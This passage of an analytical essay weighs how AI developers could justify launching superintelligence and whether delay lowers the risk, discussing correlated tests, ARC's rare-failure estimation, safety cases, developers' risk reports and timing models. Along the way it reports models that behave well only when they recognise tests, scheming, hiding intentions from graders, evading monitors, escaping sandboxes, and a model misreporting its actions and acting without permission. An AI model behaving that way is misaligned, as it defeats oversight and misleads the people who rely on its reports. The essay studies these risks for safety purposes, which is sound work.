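One pass reduces it from 20% to about 17%, ten to about 2.6%, 15 to below 1%, and 56 to below one in a million. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a fairly weak test could build confidence if every repetition gave new information.

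Suppose instead that a dangerous system which passes the first test will pass all the others too. Then ten passes give no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at about 17% even after a million tests. This could happen if the system recognises tests and behaves well whenever it thinks it is in one. It could also happen without deceit, if all the tests leave out the same situation or the same faulty model grades them all.

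The truth is probably somewhere in between, but even a small amount of this correlation invalidates the calculation. Suppose the original 20% probability of danger consists of 15 percentage points for ordinary dangerous systems, which fail each test 20% of the time, and five for systems that can always recognise a test. Repeated testing eventually rules out the ordinary ones but never the others, so the probability of danger can't fall below 5/85, or about 5.9%. Developers with a 1% limit would need some other kind of evidence.

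A failed test can be much more informative than a passed one. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal. The tests gave OpenAI a good reason to hold the model back, but a pass would have been a much weaker reason to trust it.

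### What could justify a launch

Soares has asked how anyone about to launch an AGI could reach even the 50% confidence that he and Yudkowsky require. He sorts the possible answers into three groups: checking the system's plan before anyone carries it out, understanding its thinking well enough to trust it, and relying on its record with similar tasks. He thinks all three will probably fail.

A plan powerful enough to end the danger from other AI systems would be too hard for human reviewers to check. If it included long DNA sequences meant to build a tiny factory, biologists would struggle to confirm that they built the factory and nothing else. The plan would also include experiments, with later steps that depended on the results, so anyone who approved it would be trusting the system's judgement about what to do next.

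A good record doesn't satisfy Soares either, because he can't think of any task of this kind that has a safe practice version. A system clever enough to do the real task could probably also tell when it was only practising, so its good behaviour in practice would be the perfectly correlated kind. Developers also know little about how the systems they train think. Soares considers this the weakest of his three objections, and notes that many researchers are focusing on the problem.

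Soares's pessimism about track records depends on the assumption, which many people reject, that an early AGI could overpower the rest of the world. If AI systems improve gradually instead, developers can learn something about each system from the record of its slightly weaker predecessor. Soares admits that he can't picture how this would go, and so isn't the right person to say what could justify a launch in such a world. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests a middle position. Its long-running model was far from able to take over the world, but its extra persistence already made tests designed for earlier models unreliable.

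### Estimating failures too rare to find

Some researchers hope to calculate how often a system would fail without ever seeing it fail. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out one way to do this. The centre, ARC for short, imagines an AI engineering assistant, M, which receives a project description, x, and suggests an action, M(x). A "catastrophe detector", C, returns 1 if the action would cause harm on a large scale and 0 if it wouldn't. The descriptions come from a probability distribution D, and the aim is to estimate

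P[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

If the probability of a catastrophe is one in a trillion, a billion random tests will almost certainly not produce one. But researchers might still be able to estimate the probability from the system's internal workings. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when an action scores too high on 20 measures at once. If researchers found 20 features in the network, each active 1% of the time and each pushing a different score too high, they could estimate the probability of a catastrophe as (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This assumes that the features are independent. If all 20 always switched on together, the probability would be 1%.

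The method could help with systems that recognise tests. Even a system that is very good at pretending to be harmless would occasionally mistake a test for real use and act harmfully, though it might do so too rarely for any tester to notice. ARC argues that it would still do so far more often than a harmless system, because a catastrophic plan is too complicated to produce by accident. The estimate therefore wouldn't need to be very accurate, as long as it could distinguish deliberate harm from the tiny chance of an accident.

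Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. ARC treats the assistant and the detector as one network. It starts with D, approximates the probability distribution of the activations after each layer, and uses the last one to estimate the probability that the network outputs a 1. In the simplest version, every approximation is a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. At each layer, the method keeps only the average of each activation and how each pair varies together.

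Another version describes the activations as a sum of many features that switch on independently of one another. Researchers already look for such features with sparse autoencoders, but they fit these to samples, which are unlikely to include a catastrophe. ARC calculates the fit mathematically, so its method can in principle account for events that no sample would contain. But the measure of fit still mostly rewards an accurate description of typical behaviour. A "lethality" feature might be very important for predicting a catastrophe, but the method could easily leave it out because it would add almost nothing to a description of an ordinary day's work. Finding a better measure of fit is one of the main open problems.

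So far, these methods haven't beaten an older one called importance sampling. Testers look for inputs that make the rare event more likely, use them more often than they occur in normal use, and then correct for the difference. If they make such inputs 1,000 times as common, they count each resulting failure as a thousandth of a failure. This can save a great many tests, but the testers have to find inputs that cause the failure, and ARC wanted a method that works even when nobody can find any.

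*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested both approaches on small language models. The rare event was only the model choosing a particular word or piece of a word. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the scores the model gives each possible output, and both did better than plain random sampling. The paper also points out that developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of bad behaviour. Developers already train models on failures testers find, and this would extend the training to failures nobody has found.

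*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same set-up for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One of its methods splits the activations just before the model chooses a word into a part that favours the target word and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. With 10,000 inputs there are 100 million combinations, which may produce an event that none of the original inputs did. But the two parts can be related in ways the method doesn't capture, so its estimates can be biased.

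The layer-by-layer approach also has deeper problems. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and the next layer computes the same answer again and checks that the two agree. They always will, but a method that doesn't keep track of where the first answer came from will treat them as independent coin flips and put the probability of agreement at 50%. ARC considers the approach fundamentally flawed, partly for this reason, and thinks researchers will have to model all the layers together.

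Suppose a network has a 50% chance of never failing and a 50% chance of failing on exactly one of its N possible inputs, and it is too hard to work out which case holds. A reasonable estimate of the failure rate is 1/(2N). But if the method may only consider activations that some real input would produce, it can give an estimate above zero only if the failing input exists, and nobody can tell whether it does. If the method also considers impossible activations, a network that checks its own consistency can make the estimate completely wrong.

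Computer scientists also believe that no fast method can estimate these probabilities accurately for every possible network. ARC replies that a good guess may be enough. Its example is a logic puzzle with five yes-or-no variables and three conditions. Each condition holds for seven out of eight settings, so treating them as independent gives a (7/8)³, or 67%, chance that a random setting satisfies all three. The true figure is 20 out of 32, or 62.5%. This kind of guess works well for random puzzles but can be badly wrong if somebody chose the puzzle to have an unusual answer. Training selects a network in much the same way, so ARC hopes to build up the estimate alongside training, using all the information that went into the network.

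Even a perfect calculation would depend on the detector and the distribution. Nobody knows how to build a reliable detector. ARC suggests using a weaker AI system that people trust, and giving it extra time, permission to question the stronger system, and the ability to run its own experiments. If the stronger system knew of a harmful action that the weaker one could not recognise, the estimate would be falsely reassuring. The distribution also has to include the situations in which the system would act. A hostile system might wait until it saw something that testers can't fake, such as the solution to a famous cryptographic puzzle.

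If this work succeeded, it would be one of the best answers to the problem of correlated tests. But the published results are about single words from small models, which are very different from a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence.

### Building a safety case

Developers could also combine everything they know in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in the most common notation for these diagrams.

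The argument is the easiest part to leave out. Take the claim that an AI system can't help anyone make a biological weapon. The evidence might be low scores on a biology test. An argument is then needed to show that the test covers the skills a weapon-maker would need and that the scores reflect the system's full ability. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI because it cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

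*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) helped bring the idea to AI by proposing that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law in York, object that AI researchers have borrowed the name without most of the practice. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly justify a release after training, largely by reporting that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none.

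They compare this with aircraft. People trust an aircraft because engineers designed it carefully over years, and the test flights were only one of many checks. A safety case for AI should likewise cover the choice of training data, the dangers that managers considered before trying a new design, and the monitoring after release. Otherwise it can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision the company has already made.

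This criticism is a little harsh on the 2024 proposal, which did cover development, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it briefly discusses the rest of a system's life. But they are right about the main problem, as the example of the ten tests helps to show. Evidence about how developers trained a system doesn't depend on the system behaving well in front of testers. Developers who could show that their training never rewarded deception would have a reason to start below 20% before running any tests, and no number of passes in correlated tests could do the same.

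It is harder to see how careful development could show that the risk was below a particular number. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for AI. They also note that an ordinary risk assessment multiplies probability by severity, so even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems infinitely bad. They respond by using the British test of whether further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A developer could make all the effort this test requires and still be well above the limit.

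One of their examples shows how this might happen. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a special kind of training could reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept what remains as "residual risk". That could be reasonable for a chatbot, but the developer of a superintelligence would be accepting a risk on behalf of everyone else. Also, nobody could compare the 1% with a limit on catastrophe without knowing how often scheming in a test would lead to disaster in the world.

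They sketch their own safety case, whose top claim is that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. It covers the danger that a system only pretends to share its developers' aims and the danger that it helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it lists what the developer did during training, at release and afterwards. A reader can trace any claim to its evidence and see where something is missing. But a safety case like this covers only the dangers somebody thought to include, and a superintelligence might well find another.

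### What developers now claim

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a verdict on the risk from misalignment, in words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, compared it with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no worrying new behaviour, so Anthropic considered its risk very low too. The comparison saves a lot of work, but if the company was wrong about Fable 5, it was probably wrong about Opus 5 as well.

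Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the estimated risk from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures of incidents had made the company less certain. Such uncertainty can raise an estimate even if the models are as safe as before. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low".

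*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model got the best scores so far on the behavioural audit. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and outside groups tested the model before its release. These additions should make the tests more representative, although Anthropic says that they still have limits. The verdict covers only misalignment. When tested as an agent without the safeguards that customers get, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so a bound that included misuse would need separate evidence.

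The full argument for the verdict is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). It has much the same form as a safety case, with eight main claims and several smaller ones. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting nearly everything a model does is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately hostile training, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of them. It judges that each reason alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

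Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are at least partly independent. These four probably are, because experience with earlier models and knowledge of the training process don't depend entirely on how the current model behaves in tests. But a fault that nobody knows how to detect could have gone unnoticed in the earlier models too, and then the four reasons together would be little stronger than one.

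Anthropic also claims that, if such misalignment did exist, its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A government couldn't tell from these words alone whether the model had met its bound. If "somewhat likely" means 60% and "very unlikely" means 2%, the risk from this source is 2% × 40%, or 0.8%, just under a 1% limit. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the risk is 2%, twice the limit. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that a misaligned model would always cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it.

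The company lists several ways it could be wrong. Models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, or might recognise tests more often. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, and they might have dangerous aims that appear only in certain situations. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. This review could easily catch mistakes that the company missed, but it is weak evidence against a hidden fault, since the reviewer might have the same one.

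The first of the eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That may be a good argument for the models of 2026, but it would not work for a superintelligence, which would surely have such capabilities if it had any use for them. A safety case for superintelligence would have to rely more on evidence about the system's aims, and Anthropic's individual conclusions about aims are quite modest.

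OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complications that make them harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover this stage of training but not the later use of a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In that respect, OpenAI's approach is the reverse of the one Feakins and colleagues complained about.

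Some of the guidelines would make the evidence more reliable. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and would stop work if the rate were too high. They would also keep their automated graders from seeing the model's written reasoning, so that training didn't teach it to hide bad intentions there. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that another staff member would write a dissent, looking for flaws in the safety case and assessing the risk separately. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the run, and auditors would have enough access to check the claims.

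A written dissent is a good remedy for authors who all make the same mistake, but the dissenter and the three people with a veto would still work for the company that wanted to train the model. thezvi welcomes the guidelines but worries that they list known problems one by one, and doubts that following them all would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants the company to treat an attempt at bad behaviour as an incident even when something prevents it or the model gives up. Failed attempts are more common than successful ones, so counting them would give people more data to learn from before a disaster.

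OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies in general should have to prove their safeguards are adequate before their models pass set levels of ability.

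OpenAI said it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trained its most advanced models without live internet access, monitored them, and had teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. It describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. If each layer failed independently one time in ten, all four would fail together one time in 10,000. But a model good enough at finding weaknesses to escape its sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor, and then the true figure could be much closer to one in ten.

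## Working out whether delay lowers the risk

Suppose governments ban superintelligence for ten years, but nobody does any safety research in that time. Launching a superintelligence on the day the ban ends would be just as dangerous as on the day it began. The delay would still be worth something, because people would have had ten more years before facing the danger.

A delay postpones transition risk, the one-off probability that building or launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and may also reduce it if researchers use the time well. But a delay also prolongs people's exposure to background risk, the yearly probability of death or catastrophe from everything else, such as war, pandemics or old age. A later launch is safer than an early one only if the delay reduces transition risk.

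Delay can still be attractive even if it doesn't lower the risk. If AI were going to kill everyone in ten years, pausing for five years would give people that much longer to live. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, agrees that this would be a good reason to delay an asteroid, which brings no benefits. But superintelligence might cure diseases, so a pause would also delay any cures, and some people would die waiting for them.

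### When another year is worth it

Suppose the transition risk today is 20%, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. Suppose also that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Extinction during the wait prevents a good outcome only if the launch would have succeeded, which had an 80% chance. The added danger therefore offsets only 0.08 points of the gain, so waiting is clearly worth it.

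Each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so the gain from waiting shrinks as the launch gets safer. Once the transition risk has fallen to 1%, another year removes only 0.1 percentage points, while the losses from waiting stay almost the same, so further delay is no longer worthwhile.

In symbols, let R be the transition risk, s the rate of safety progress (the proportion by which R falls per year of delay) and h the background risk per year. Another year removes about sR and costs about h(1 − R). Waiting pays until the two are equal, which happens when

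R = h/(h + s).

To find out how long that takes, treat both processes as continuous. The probability that people survive until time t is e^(−ht), and by then the transition risk has fallen from its starting value, R₀, to R₀e^(−st). The probability that they survive and then launch successfully is

e^(−ht) × (1 − R₀e^(−st)),

which is highest when R reaches h/(h + s). The best wait is (1/s) × ln[R₀(h + s)/h] years, or no wait at all if that comes out negative. Binder published this minimalist model in 2021, and Bostrom cites it among the earlier work on his own question.

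The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 20% and a background risk of 0.1% a year. The numbers are only illustrations. Because the risk falls continuously, a rate of 50% a year leaves about 61% of it after one year, not half.

| Rate of safety progress | Launch once transition risk is | Wait | Total risk, including other dangers during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 0.2% | 9 years | 1.1% |
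| 10% a year | 1.0% | 30 years | 3.9% |
| 1% a year | 9.1% | 79 years | 16.0% |
| 0.5% a year | 16.7% | 36 years | 19.7% |
| 0.4% a year or less | 20% or more | None | 20% |

The wait gets longer as progress slows, up to about 80 years, and then gets shorter again. Fast progress lowers the risk quickly, so the wait is short. Very slow progress lowers it so little that people should soon stop waiting and launch, even though launching is still nearly as dangerous as it was at the start. A long wait in this table therefore doesn't mean that delay works well. The 79-year wait cuts the total risk only from 20% to 16%, while the nine-year wait cuts it to about 1%.

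Whether waiting helps also depends on the starting risk, R. Waiting initially lowers the total risk only if s is greater than h(1 − R)/R. If the transition risk is 50%, the rate of safety progress has to exceed the background risk. At 20% it has to be more than four times the background risk, and at 1% more than 99 times, or nearly 10% a year if the background risk is 0.1%. So someone who thinks a launch today would probably go well needs much faster progress to justify a delay than someone who expects disaster.

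### Which other dangers to count

The 0.1% in the table is close to the figure derived from published guesses about other threats to humanity. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) takes most of its figures from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe (extinction or something comparably permanent) at one in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war and climate change, and much lower for asteroids and supervolcanoes. Together, the dangers that build up steadily like this come to about 0.003% a year.

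McAleese compared this with his own guess that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. A year's delay would then do about 300 times as much good as harm. He concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without adding much risk.

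But Ord found a much larger danger in other new technologies, such as engineered viruses. His figures for these come to about 8% over the century, almost as much as the 10% he gives for AI. Spread evenly, that adds about 0.08% a year, which brings the background risk close to 0.1% and cuts the advantage of waiting from about 300 times to about 12. McAleese says his own estimate of one percentage point a year is very uncertain, but good enough if it is within a factor of ten of the truth. If it were ten times too high, the advantage would still be about 30 times when counting only nuclear war and asteroids, but only about 1.2 times with the new technologies included.

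He also considered rushing superintelligence so that it arrives before the other dangerous technologies and can help people handle them, but rushing leaves less time for alignment research. He prefers to slow all the dangerous technologies together and speed up the protective ones, a policy Bostrom named "differential technological development". If that worked, the background risk during the wait might stay closer to 0.003%.

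McAleese also assumes a different pattern of progress from the one in the table, with research removing one percentage point of risk every year instead of a fixed proportion of what remains. Under that assumption, the gain from waiting doesn't shrink as the launch gets safer. With a background risk of 0.1%, people should keep waiting until the transition risk is practically zero, which would take about 50 years if it started at 50%.

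The answer is different for someone who counts the deaths of people alive today instead of the risk of extinction. Bostrom assumes these people have an average of 40 years left, which he models as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the transition risk starts at 20% and safety progresses at a rate of 50% a year, people should wait about three years, until the risk has fallen to 4.8%. If the rate is 10% or slower, they should launch immediately, because the break-even risk is 20% or higher.

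Bostrom's own model gives nearly the same results. It maximises expected years of life, so it also counts the years people live before the launch. In his model, the time to launch is when

R = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are still the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate of safety progress. This is the simple rule with a small correction for m₁. If superintelligence did nothing to lower the risk of death, m₁ would equal m₀ and the right-hand side would be zero, so no amount of risk would be worth taking.

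The table gives some of his results. His rates are the actual fall over a year, so 50% means that the risk halves.

| Yearly fall in transition risk | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
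| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are short, and the longest again occur when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow. Discounting future years by 3% makes people more patient. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait grows from 14 years to 76.

A short wait can leave a lot of risk. A critic in the online discussion *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is "acceptable"* points out that if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the launch in Bostrom's model comes while the risk is still 32%. The critic compares this to killing a large part of humanity so that the rest can prosper, and thinks anyone who cares even slightly about more than existing people should find the gamble worse. Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked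 everything on some tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and only wanted to work out what follows from it.

The constant 2.5% risk of death also puts too many deaths in the first few years, which is when a short pause would take place. Only about 0.8% of the world's population now dies each year, because most people are fairly young and will die much later. With h at 0.8%, a starting risk of 20% and a rate of safety progress of 10%, the simple rule recommends waiting about ten years instead of not waiting at all. The right wait is probably somewhat shorter, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to wait than Bostrom's results suggest.

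Binder noticed that, under this rule, a government may also want to launch earlier than is best for humanity as a whole. If s is 10% and h is 0.1%, humanity should wait until the transition risk falls to 1%. But a government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would want to launch once it fell to about 9%.

### What the timing rule leaves out

In the simple version of the rule, only a successful launch counts. Since a constant background risk will eventually end humanity anyway, the rule favors any launch over never launching, even one with a 99.9% chance of killing everyone. That is a strange recommendation for people who could otherwise expect to live another 40 years. Bostrom's model counts those years, so it can recommend never launching. If safety research is making no progress, it does so at a transition risk of 99%, or 50% with a 3% discount.

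The rule also treats the background risk as fixed, although people can change it. Bostrom imagines everyone becoming confident that, within five years, a medical breakthrough would slow age-related decline by 90%. People might then sensibly put off superintelligence for 50 years, because no more of them would die during that wait than die in ten years now. When a reader suggested freezing the dying until medicine could revive them, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or, better still, in longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay. Someone who wants more time for alignment research therefore has a good reason to fund research on ageing too.

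Finally, the rule assumes a single decision-maker who knows both rates and can choose the date. Nobody is in that position. A government might want to wait 30 years but be able to hold its rivals back for only two. Someone who doesn't know whether s is 10% or 0.4% can't tell from the rule whether to wait 30 years or launch today.

### How much safety a year of delay buys

Nobody has measured s, and developers can't determine it by testing today's models. Most of the disagreement about delay comes from different guesses about s, as an online exchange between Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research shows.

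Barnett doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. Greenblatt replied that a well-timed pause of five years or less could cut the risk enormously, because it would allow far more safety work in total. He thought it would cut the risk by about half, and was open to a larger reduction. Barnett acknowledged that he hadn't said much to justify his view, and Greenblatt's figure was also a judgement rather than a calculation.

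If Greenblatt is right, s is about 14% a year. The table shows how a five-year pause would then change the probability that a person, or humanity, survives until the launch and the launch succeeds.

| Background risk | Starting at 20%: launch now | Starting at 20%: after five years | Starting at 50%: launch now | Starting at 50%: after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year (extinction) | 80% | 90% | 50% | 75% |
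| 0.8% a year (current deaths) | 80% | 86% | 50% | 72% |
| 2.5% a year (Bostrom's constant rate) | 80% | 79% | 50% | 66% |

The pause is a good idea in five of the six cases and makes almost no difference in the other. If Barnett is right that the pause leaves the transition risk practically unchanged, it makes things worse in all six.

They also disagreed about how much safety people should demand in return for a year's delay. Greenblatt would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points. If the deaths during the delay were its only harm, he would accept it for as little as 0.002 points. Barnett thought common-sense morality would require a cut closer to one point, since people spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt answered that people don't spend much on defeating ageing either. Barnett replied that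 much ordinary medicine treats the diseases of old age, and Greenblatt partly conceded this.

A five-year delay that halved a 20% risk would cut it by ten percentage points, or two a year, which is enough to satisfy either of them. Elsewhere Barnett has written that he would seriously consider supporting a five-year delay that cut the risk by ten points, but wouldn't support one that cut it by 0.001. So their moral disagreement matters less here than their disagreement about what researchers could achieve in five years.

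Barnett separately objects to the moral case for very long delays, which assumes that human extinction would destroy the whole long future. An asteroid would do that, he says, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own, with minds whose lives mattered as much as human lives do. Every generation dies and is replaced by another, and he isn't convinced that replacement by AI would be much worse from an impartial point of view. He thinks it would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but they also lose the most from delay.

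Barnett illustrates this with a ten-year pause that cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause. If AI could have saved them all, 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die because of the pause, to remove a 1% chance of losing everyone. The timing rule also favors launching here, since with those death and progress rates, people who care only about those now alive should launch once the transition risk is below about 11%. But the result depends on the 2%. Barnett took that figure from another writer, who replied that it was a lower bound and that he expected a pause to cut the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year.

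Other readers objected that people share far more of their values with their grandchildren than they would with an AI civilisation, and that nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious. Barnett answers that, given this uncertainty, an AI civilisation could also turn out to be worth more than a human one. He is right that the usual argument assumes something about the value of what would replace humanity. But uncertainty about that value is a poor reason to hurry, because a replacement would probably be permanent and people who wait can still launch the AI systems later.

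### Ways delay could backfire

Delay could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, and *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* replies to five objections to delay, three of them from Kokotajlo.

One of Kokotajlo's objections is that computing power would keep getting cheaper during a pause on training more powerful models. If the amount a dollar buys kept doubling every two years, a company could use 32 times as much for the same money after ten years. AI might then advance sharply within months of the pause ending, and developers would lose the chance to learn from each model before building the next. McAleese worries more that cheap hardware would bring superintelligence within reach of small laboratories that can't afford safety teams and are hard for inspectors to find. In the worst case, anyone could build it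 on a home computer.

McAleese thinks slowing down hardware as well would help but would be difficult, because chipmakers have strong reasons to keep improving their products. He considers it more practical to let only trusted customers use large amounts of computing power. Another option would be for the leading companies to buy as much hardware as they can now, so that one of them develops advanced AI before the small laboratories do, but the lost time for alignment research could easily outweigh the benefit.

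Stockpiled computing power may cancel only part of the benefit of a pause. If research cuts the transition risk from 20% to 10% and a sudden jump from the stockpile then adds five percentage points, the later launch is still safer. It would be more dangerous only if the jump added more than ten points. *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* points out that the stockpile also matters less if AI was going to leap ahead anyway, but says the stockpiling objection needs more thought.

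A pause can do more damage if only the careful developers take part. Suppose a careful company has a 70% chance of launching first, with a transition risk of 10%, and its reckless rival has a 30% chance of launching first, with a risk of 40%. If the first launch settles everything, the total risk is

(0.7 × 10%) + (0.3 × 40%) = 19%.

Now the careful company pauses and halves its own risk to 5%, but its chance of launching first falls to 30%. The total becomes

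(0.3 × 5%) + (0.7 × 40%) = 29.5%.

The company has made its own system twice as safe and the world considerably less safe.

*Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* argues that the delay should be global, or at least cover every country likely to build AGI. Readers doubted that governments would agree to this or trust one another to comply. Some feared that a ban would drive the work into secret military laboratories, where nobody would be free to point out a fatal mistake. Bostrom thinks the least dangerous pause is one in which the leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries might agree to suspend their large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking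 that their biggest data centres were idle.

Supporters of a pause reply that cheating and secret programmes only show what happens when a pause fails, not that a successful one would be harmful. That is fair, but a government has to decide whether to attempt a pause before it knows whether the pause will work. In the example, the careful company would do better to keep working unless its rival stopped too.

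The world could also become more dangerous while people wait. Bostrom fears that systems just short of AGI could spread biological weapons, enable vast swarms of drones or help start a major war. These dangers would raise h in the timing rule. If h rose from 0.1% to 1% a year, the best wait at a 10% rate of safety progress would fall from 30 years to eight. War could also raise the transition risk, because frightened governments take more chances. Greenblatt guesses that each year there is about a 1% chance of a shock that could leave less careful people in charge of AI, which is partly why he asks for as much as 0.1 points of safety in return for a year's delay.

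But time could improve the world too. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, if companies take longer to automate AI research, governments and businesses will have had time to get used to AI, and progress after automation will probably be slower. The same period could also bring more propaganda and a greater danger from biological weapons. McAleese adds that genetic engineering might eventually produce much more intelligent researchers. They would speed up both AI and alignment, but he thinks alignment would gain more because it depends more on foresight and less on trial and error.

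Some of the damage could be political. Kokotajlo worried that calls for delay would turn AI researchers against the people working on safety. *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* suggests that a separate group could make the case for delay, and that the threat of a delay would give companies a reason to spend more on alignment. Kokotajlo said that evidence of such an effect could change his mind. Bostrom also worries that people would see a pause that came too early as pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered.

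A pause could also go on for too long, and how much harm that does depends on which background risk people count. Suppose the starting risk is 20% and the rate of safety progress is 50%. If the background risk is a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the best wait is nine years, and a pause becomes worse than launching immediately only after about 220 years. If the background risk is Bostrom's 2.5% chance of death, the best wait is three years, and a nine-year pause is no better than launching immediately.

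## Turning extra time into safety research

The timing rule doesn't account for changes in the rate of safety progress. Thousands of researchers who can study the dangerous system itself will make far more progress in a year than a few hundred who have to guess what it will be like. A government that orders a five-year delay allows more time for research but doesn't determine how much of it gets done.

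### What researchers need besides time

Turning extra time into safety research requires people to do the work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) calls human researchers the bottleneck in alignment, because the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. A delay gives the field time to recruit. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts with 1,000 researchers and grows by a fifth each year. The first five years of a ten-year delay would provide about 7,400 person-years of work, and the last five about 18,500. A ten-year delay would therefore provide about three and a half times as much work as a five-year delay. But if nobody left, about 60% of the researchers at the end of the ten years would have less than five years' experience.

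Researchers also need computing power, which the Superalignment team couldn't get. A pause on training larger models could help by freeing up many chips. But the companies that own them could just as easily use them to serve more customers.

Even with plenty of people and chips, somebody has to divide up the work and combine the results. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the means of coordinating them. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one such means, as it lets a single project make good use of more computing power at once. If a government suddenly gave alignment research ten times as much money, much of it might go to people unknowingly duplicating each other's experiments.

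Researchers also need access to the right systems. Nobody studying a chatbot in 2022 could have watched an agent work on one problem for days and look for ways around its restrictions, as OpenAI's model did in 2026. Researchers also need feedback on whether a method has worked. They can measure whether a model flatters its users less the same afternoon they try to change it, but they can't measure how a superintelligence would behave once nobody could correct it.

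### Work that more people can't speed up

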